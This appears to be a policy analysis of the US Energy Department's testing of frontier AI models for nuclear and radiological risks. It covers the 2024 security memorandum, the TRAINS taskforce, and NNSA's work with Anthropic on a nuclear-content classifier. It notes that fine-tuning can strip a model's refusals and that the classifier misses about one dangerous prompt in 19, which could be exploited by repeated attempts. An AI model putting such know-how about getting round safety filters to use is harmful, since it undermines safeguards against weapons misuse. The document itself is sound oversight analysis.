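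Fu comes closest to replying in an October 2024 Nextgov/FCW interview, *Bridging security and productivity at Energy*. She said DOE could see what AI was capable of in open research, do further work on the national security side, and let the two inform each other "as two sides of the same coin". The interviewer had asked what DOE was doing with AI, not whether it could be neutral, so it would be unfair to treat her answer as a considered defence.

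The argument is convincing about competence, because people who train models know where the weak points are, and a tester who has never built one will miss things. But it does not address independence. An accountant who keeps a company's books knows them better than anyone, but is not allowed to audit them because he would be checking his own work.

Charles Yang, an adviser in Fu's office, told Latitude Media that December that DOE was not competing with industry and was "working closely with them". That eases the worry that DOE is a rival to the companies whose models it tests, but not the worry that it is their partner. DOE's internal structure is a little more reassuring, since NNSA largely handles its weapons-related testing while other parts of the department do much of its AI research. But in her Senate testimony, Fu described NNSA as well placed both to advance AI and to identify its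 risks, and one of the uses she proposed for FASST was to speed up the modernisation of the nuclear deterrent.

The conflict is sharpest over models that DOE builds itself. Hanke and colleagues urged the department not to put resources into models likely to create pandemic-level risks unless a formal process had first weighed the benefits, and never to make such models public. Kaushik told Axios that a model trained on classified data could become "a single point of attack" for spies. Nothing in the memorandum stops Commerce from running unclassified tests on DOE's models. But if DOE trained a model on weapons secrets, the people best qualified to test it would be colleagues of those who built it.

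Because of Restricted Data, a more neutral body could not realistically replace DOE in testing AI models for nuclear risks. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) suggested that DOE design its safety tests with the AI Safety Institute and outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. That would work for the unclassified tests. For the classified ones, DOE could let a few Commerce staff with the right clearances sit in and read the model's answers themselves, rather than hear DOE's conclusions afterwards. The memorandum allows this but does not require it.

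## From the October 2024 security memorandum to December 2026

On 24 October 2024, six weeks after Fu testified to the Senate, President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI. It gave instructions with deadlines, whereas DOE's earlier agreement with Commerce was voluntary and either department could drop it.

### What the president told DOE to do

The White House memorandum gave the main task to DOE. "Acting primarily through" NNSA, DOE was to "seek to develop the capability" to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. It needed computers that could run both open and classified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data, as well as a regularly updated set of automated tests and an interface for human red-teamers. DOE also had to work out the technical and legal steps for quickly moving models, including company-owned models, onto those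 computers.

| DOE's task | Time allowed | Date due |
|---|---|---|
| Seek to build the nuclear and radiological testing capability | 120 days | 21 February 2025 |
| Complete first evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of NNSA receiving it | 180 days | 22 April 2025 |
| Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests, with Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | 210 days | 22 May 2025 |
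| Set up a pilot project able to run such tests | 270 days | 21 July 2025 |
| Send the president the first annual assessment of nuclear and radiological results | 270 days | 21 July 2025 |

All five dates fell after Biden left office, so meeting them was up to the Trump administration.

NNSA was to test models unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Commercial chatbots usually refuse to discuss bomb design, but the model may still know about it. Someone who steals a model, or downloads an open one, can train the refusals away. NNSA could test a modified copy to see what such a person would have.

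The memorandum also filled two gaps in the 2024 agreement. It gave classified cyber tests, which neither department had taken on, to the National Security Agency, and it made the AI Safety Institute the main channel for telling a developer that its model could do serious public harm. Other agencies had to send the institute their results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the institute's own testing did not cover nuclear risks.

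DOE had a weaker role in testing for chemical and biological weapons risks. It shared the roadmap with two other bodies and had to set up only a pilot on its own. The roadmap also had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. When a government laboratory asks a model for a more dangerous germ and then checks the answer, its work looks to Russia or China a lot like research on biological weapons, which an international treaty bans.

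The next day, DOE's press release *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) described the department's job more grandly, saying the memorandum directed it to "lead, via NNSA" the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk on behalf of the whole government. That is a fair account of who was in charge. But the president had told DOE to try to build a testing capability, which suggests that the evaluations Fu had described to the Senate in September were still some way short of a regular testing service.

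### TRAINS

On 20 November 2024 the AI Safety Institute launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as DOE and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Together, the members were to develop new tests and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming in fields ranging from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities.

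The Energy Department's version of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), names the ten laboratories. They include Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design and maintain nuclear weapons, and others better known for open science, such as Brookhaven and Berkeley. One of the ten, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, sent an applied research psychologist, Jessica Baweja, and the head of its generative AI programme. Baweja said in a laboratory article (PNNL, 2024) that the taskforce would let experts evaluate models "before they are deployed".

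DOE thus supplied much of the expertise, while Commerce ran the meetings. Fu had told the Senate she hoped to bring NNSA's experience to the institute, and TRAINS was a way to do that. TRAINS did not give anyone new power over companies, which could still decline to hand over a model.

### Fu after the election

Donald Trump had promised to revoke Executive Order 14110, which led DOE to create Fu's office. When Latitude Media asked her about the mood there in December 2024, she replied that it was "actually in the first Trump administration" that DOE had created an AI office, and that hers had grown out of it. *Energy Department Launches AI and Technology Office* (Ziadeh, 2019) reported that Rick Perry, Trump's first energy secretary, had set up an Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office. Fu didn't mention that DOE had dissolved that office in 2023 and sent most of its work elsewhere.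 Still, the history was sensible to point out to an incoming administration that might otherwise see her office as Biden's.

The interviewer also asked about calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI". Fu said the comparison appealed to her because of the original project's scale and urgency, and she talked about using AI to solve problems and meeting its demand for energy. In the published excerpts, she did not mention testing models.

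She kept her job for at least a few months under Trump. Mintz's *DOE Organization Update* (2025), a law firm's chart of the department dated 30 May 2025, still lists "Helen Fu" as head of CET. In October, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) described a governance board with the chief AI officer as vice-chair and the director of CET as secretariat. Fu had held both posts. The plan doesn't name anyone, but it would be odd for one person to fill both roles on the board, so she had probably given up at least one of the posts by then.

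The public record of Fu at DOE ends there. It does not show when she left, and it contains no statement from her about model testing after 2024. Her official online biography still listed her as director of CET after the department had removed that office from its organisation chart, so it is not evidence that she was still in the job.

### What happened to her office and the agreement

DOE reorganised in November 2025. FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* noted that CET was no longer on the organisation chart and suggested that a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum might have taken over some of its work. The American Institute of Physics reported instead that DOE had renamed CET the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps.

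The Department of Energy's *Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps FY 2027 Congressional Justification* supports AIP's account. It gives the roadmaps office "primary responsibility for coordinating" AI work across the department, the same phrase DOE had used for CET, and the office's account code contains "NEW_CET". The office's director is the deputy chief AI officer, a lower title than Fu's. DOE requested $3 million and eight staff for the office. The request covers roadmaps, coordination and responsible use of AI within the department, and does not mention testing companies' models.

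This probably mattered less for testing than it might seem, because Fu's office never did the tests. NNSA, a separate part of DOE, did them. But the link with Commerce may have suffered. The 2024 agreement had named Fu and Elizabeth Kelly as its coordinators, and Kelly left the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreement runs until August 2029 unless one side has given notice.

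When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he ended its requirement for DOE testing tools but did not cancel the security memorandum, a separate document.

### What DOE says it does now

The Department of Energy continued to say that it leads, through NNSA, the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. Its *AI* page, in a version that includes an item from June 2025, repeats the Biden-era sentence almost word for word.

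The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), published that October, says that NNSA had developed a red-teaming capability to study how a model could help a terrorist group, or a country without nuclear weapons, to develop "a nascent nuclear weapon capability". A terrorist group may need help with basic physics and obtaining material, while a government with its own physicists may be stuck on one difficult engineering step, so a model that is useless to the group could still be valuable to the government. The strategy also says that NNSA's own AI models, built to help detect the spread of nuclear weapons, are "critical for assessing nuclear-related risks of external proprietary models". So by then DOE was using AI to help test AI, much as Rick Stevens of Argonne had told senators in 2023 that it would have to.

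Most of the strategy, however, is about using AI. One of its examples is Los Alamos's work with OpenAI to install the company's models on the Venado supercomputer for national security research. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and Holland & Knight (2025) described DOE's science branch as having a leading role. A week later NNSA asked companies how they could help bring AI into its own operations, including classified ones, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA requests info on AI capabilities in national security* (2025). NNSA kept testing models, but these projects gave DOE more reasons to stay on good terms with the companies that make them.

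By December 2026 DOE had replaced "AI" with "SI" on much of its website, because a September executive order had directed agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence". DOE's *What is Super Intelligence?* page still says the department is "leading the way" in developing adversarial tests for CBRN threats. It also lists cyber threats to the power grid, which are clearly within DOE's remit.

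### Anthropic's nuclear filter

The best-documented nuclear testing is NNSA's work with Anthropic, which was not Fu's project. NNSA's specialists were already red-teaming a Claude model in April 2024, according to Axios, months before DOE and Commerce signed their agreement.

Anthropic said in August 2025 that it had used NNSA's list of warning signs to build a classifier, a second AI system that reads conversations with Claude and separates worrying ones from harmless ones about topics such as reactors or medicine.

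NNSA and Anthropic then had to test the classifier. NNSA could not hand over secrets, and Anthropic did not want to give a weapons agency its customers' conversations, so they settled on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds, some dangerous and some innocent, and compared the classifier's labels with the correct ones. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms.

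Those are good figures, but they need some care. The classifier missed about one dangerous prompt in 19, and a determined person can try more than 19 times. The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks. A common rule of thumb says that if something never happens in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If 150 of the prompts were innocent, the true rate of false alarms could be

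3 ÷ 150 = 2 per cent,

or 20,000 in every million innocent conversations about nuclear subjects. In fact Anthropic did get false alarms once it ran the classifier on real traffic, when events in the Middle East had people asking Claude about nuclear weapons. Looking at related conversations together helped it recognise these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who had not known that it was switched on.

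Anthropic did not publish what NNSA learned about Claude itself. Readers know roughly how well the filter works, but not how much Claude could help a bomb-maker if the filter failed. That unanswered question underlies Heidy Khlaaf's objection to the filter. NNSA may well be able to answer it, but cannot do so in public.

### Testing before release in 2026

In May 2026 the government announced that it would test more frontier models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide models with few or no safeguards, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. The tests were to go through TRAINS, which the newsletter mistakenly described as new. NIST had announced the taskforce in 2024, and in May 2026 it updated that announcement to say that the taskforce had continued under CAISI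 and now included people from more than ten agencies.

The newsletter lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the focus of the new tests, but not nuclear weapons. The most likely explanation is that Commerce's testers still leave nuclear questions to NNSA. The companies' agreements are not public, so it is unclear whether NNSA gets the same early copies of the models. If it does not, it may be testing some models only after millions of people have started using them.

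The announcement came about a month after Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit weaknesses in major operating systems. So the administration apparently changed its mind because of hacking, a field in which DOE's expertise is mostly limited to the power grid. Fu's argument for DOE was strongest on nuclear weapons, which by 2026 were no longer the White House's main worry.

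The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September 2026 relies on internal safety teams and outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies were to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. Neither measure gives DOE a role. But an auditor without a Q clearance cannot check a model's answer to a nuclear question any better than the company can, so the accord does not replace NNSA.

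### A bill to make DOE's tests compulsory

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would go much further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require DOE to set up a testing programme within 90 days and forbid companies to release an advanced model without taking part. A company that broke the rule would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

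Under Fu's approach, a careless developer can refuse to be tested, and the bill would fix that. It would also make DOE responsible for loss-of-control testing, which the 2024 agreement had left to Commerce and for which DOE's nuclear secrets are no help. The bill picks out models by the 10^26 threshold, which Fu had called "imperfect". That flaw is tolerable in a rule about who must file a report but more serious in a rule about who may release a product, because a company could build a dangerous model with slightly less computation and escape the test.

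### Can anyone check the results?

The public cannot check what NNSA finds, an existing complaint that a compulsory test would make more pressing. DOE's strategy and web pages describe its testing but give no results. The 2024 memorandum sends the annual assessment to the president and does not require DOE to publish any of it.

Mistakes in secret tests can go unnoticed because outside researchers can't repeat the work, as they do in open research. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether DOE is testing a company's models less strictly because it uses them at Los Alamos.

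Even so, much of the secrecy is justified. Publishing the answers, or even the scores, would give secrets away. A terrorist could use a ranking of models by nuclear knowledge to choose one, and a public list of the signs that NNSA looks for would help people avoid them.

These reasons justify only some of DOE's secrecy. DOE could publish how many models NNSA tested in a year, how long each test took, and whether the developers fixed the problems it found, since none of this would help anyone build a bomb. The memorandum also asked DOE to tell the president whether its testing methods were adequate, and an unclassified version of that statement would be useful to everyone else. There is some reason to worry that the methods are inadequate. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) wrote from Los Alamos, in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, that the national laboratories lacked "the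 scale of effort" to avoid being surprised by what AI makes possible. They had an interest in saying so, because they were arguing for a larger programme at laboratories like their own, but they were also better placed than most to know. Where details must stay secret, members of Congress and staff with the right clearances could read the full assessments and say publicly whether they trust them.
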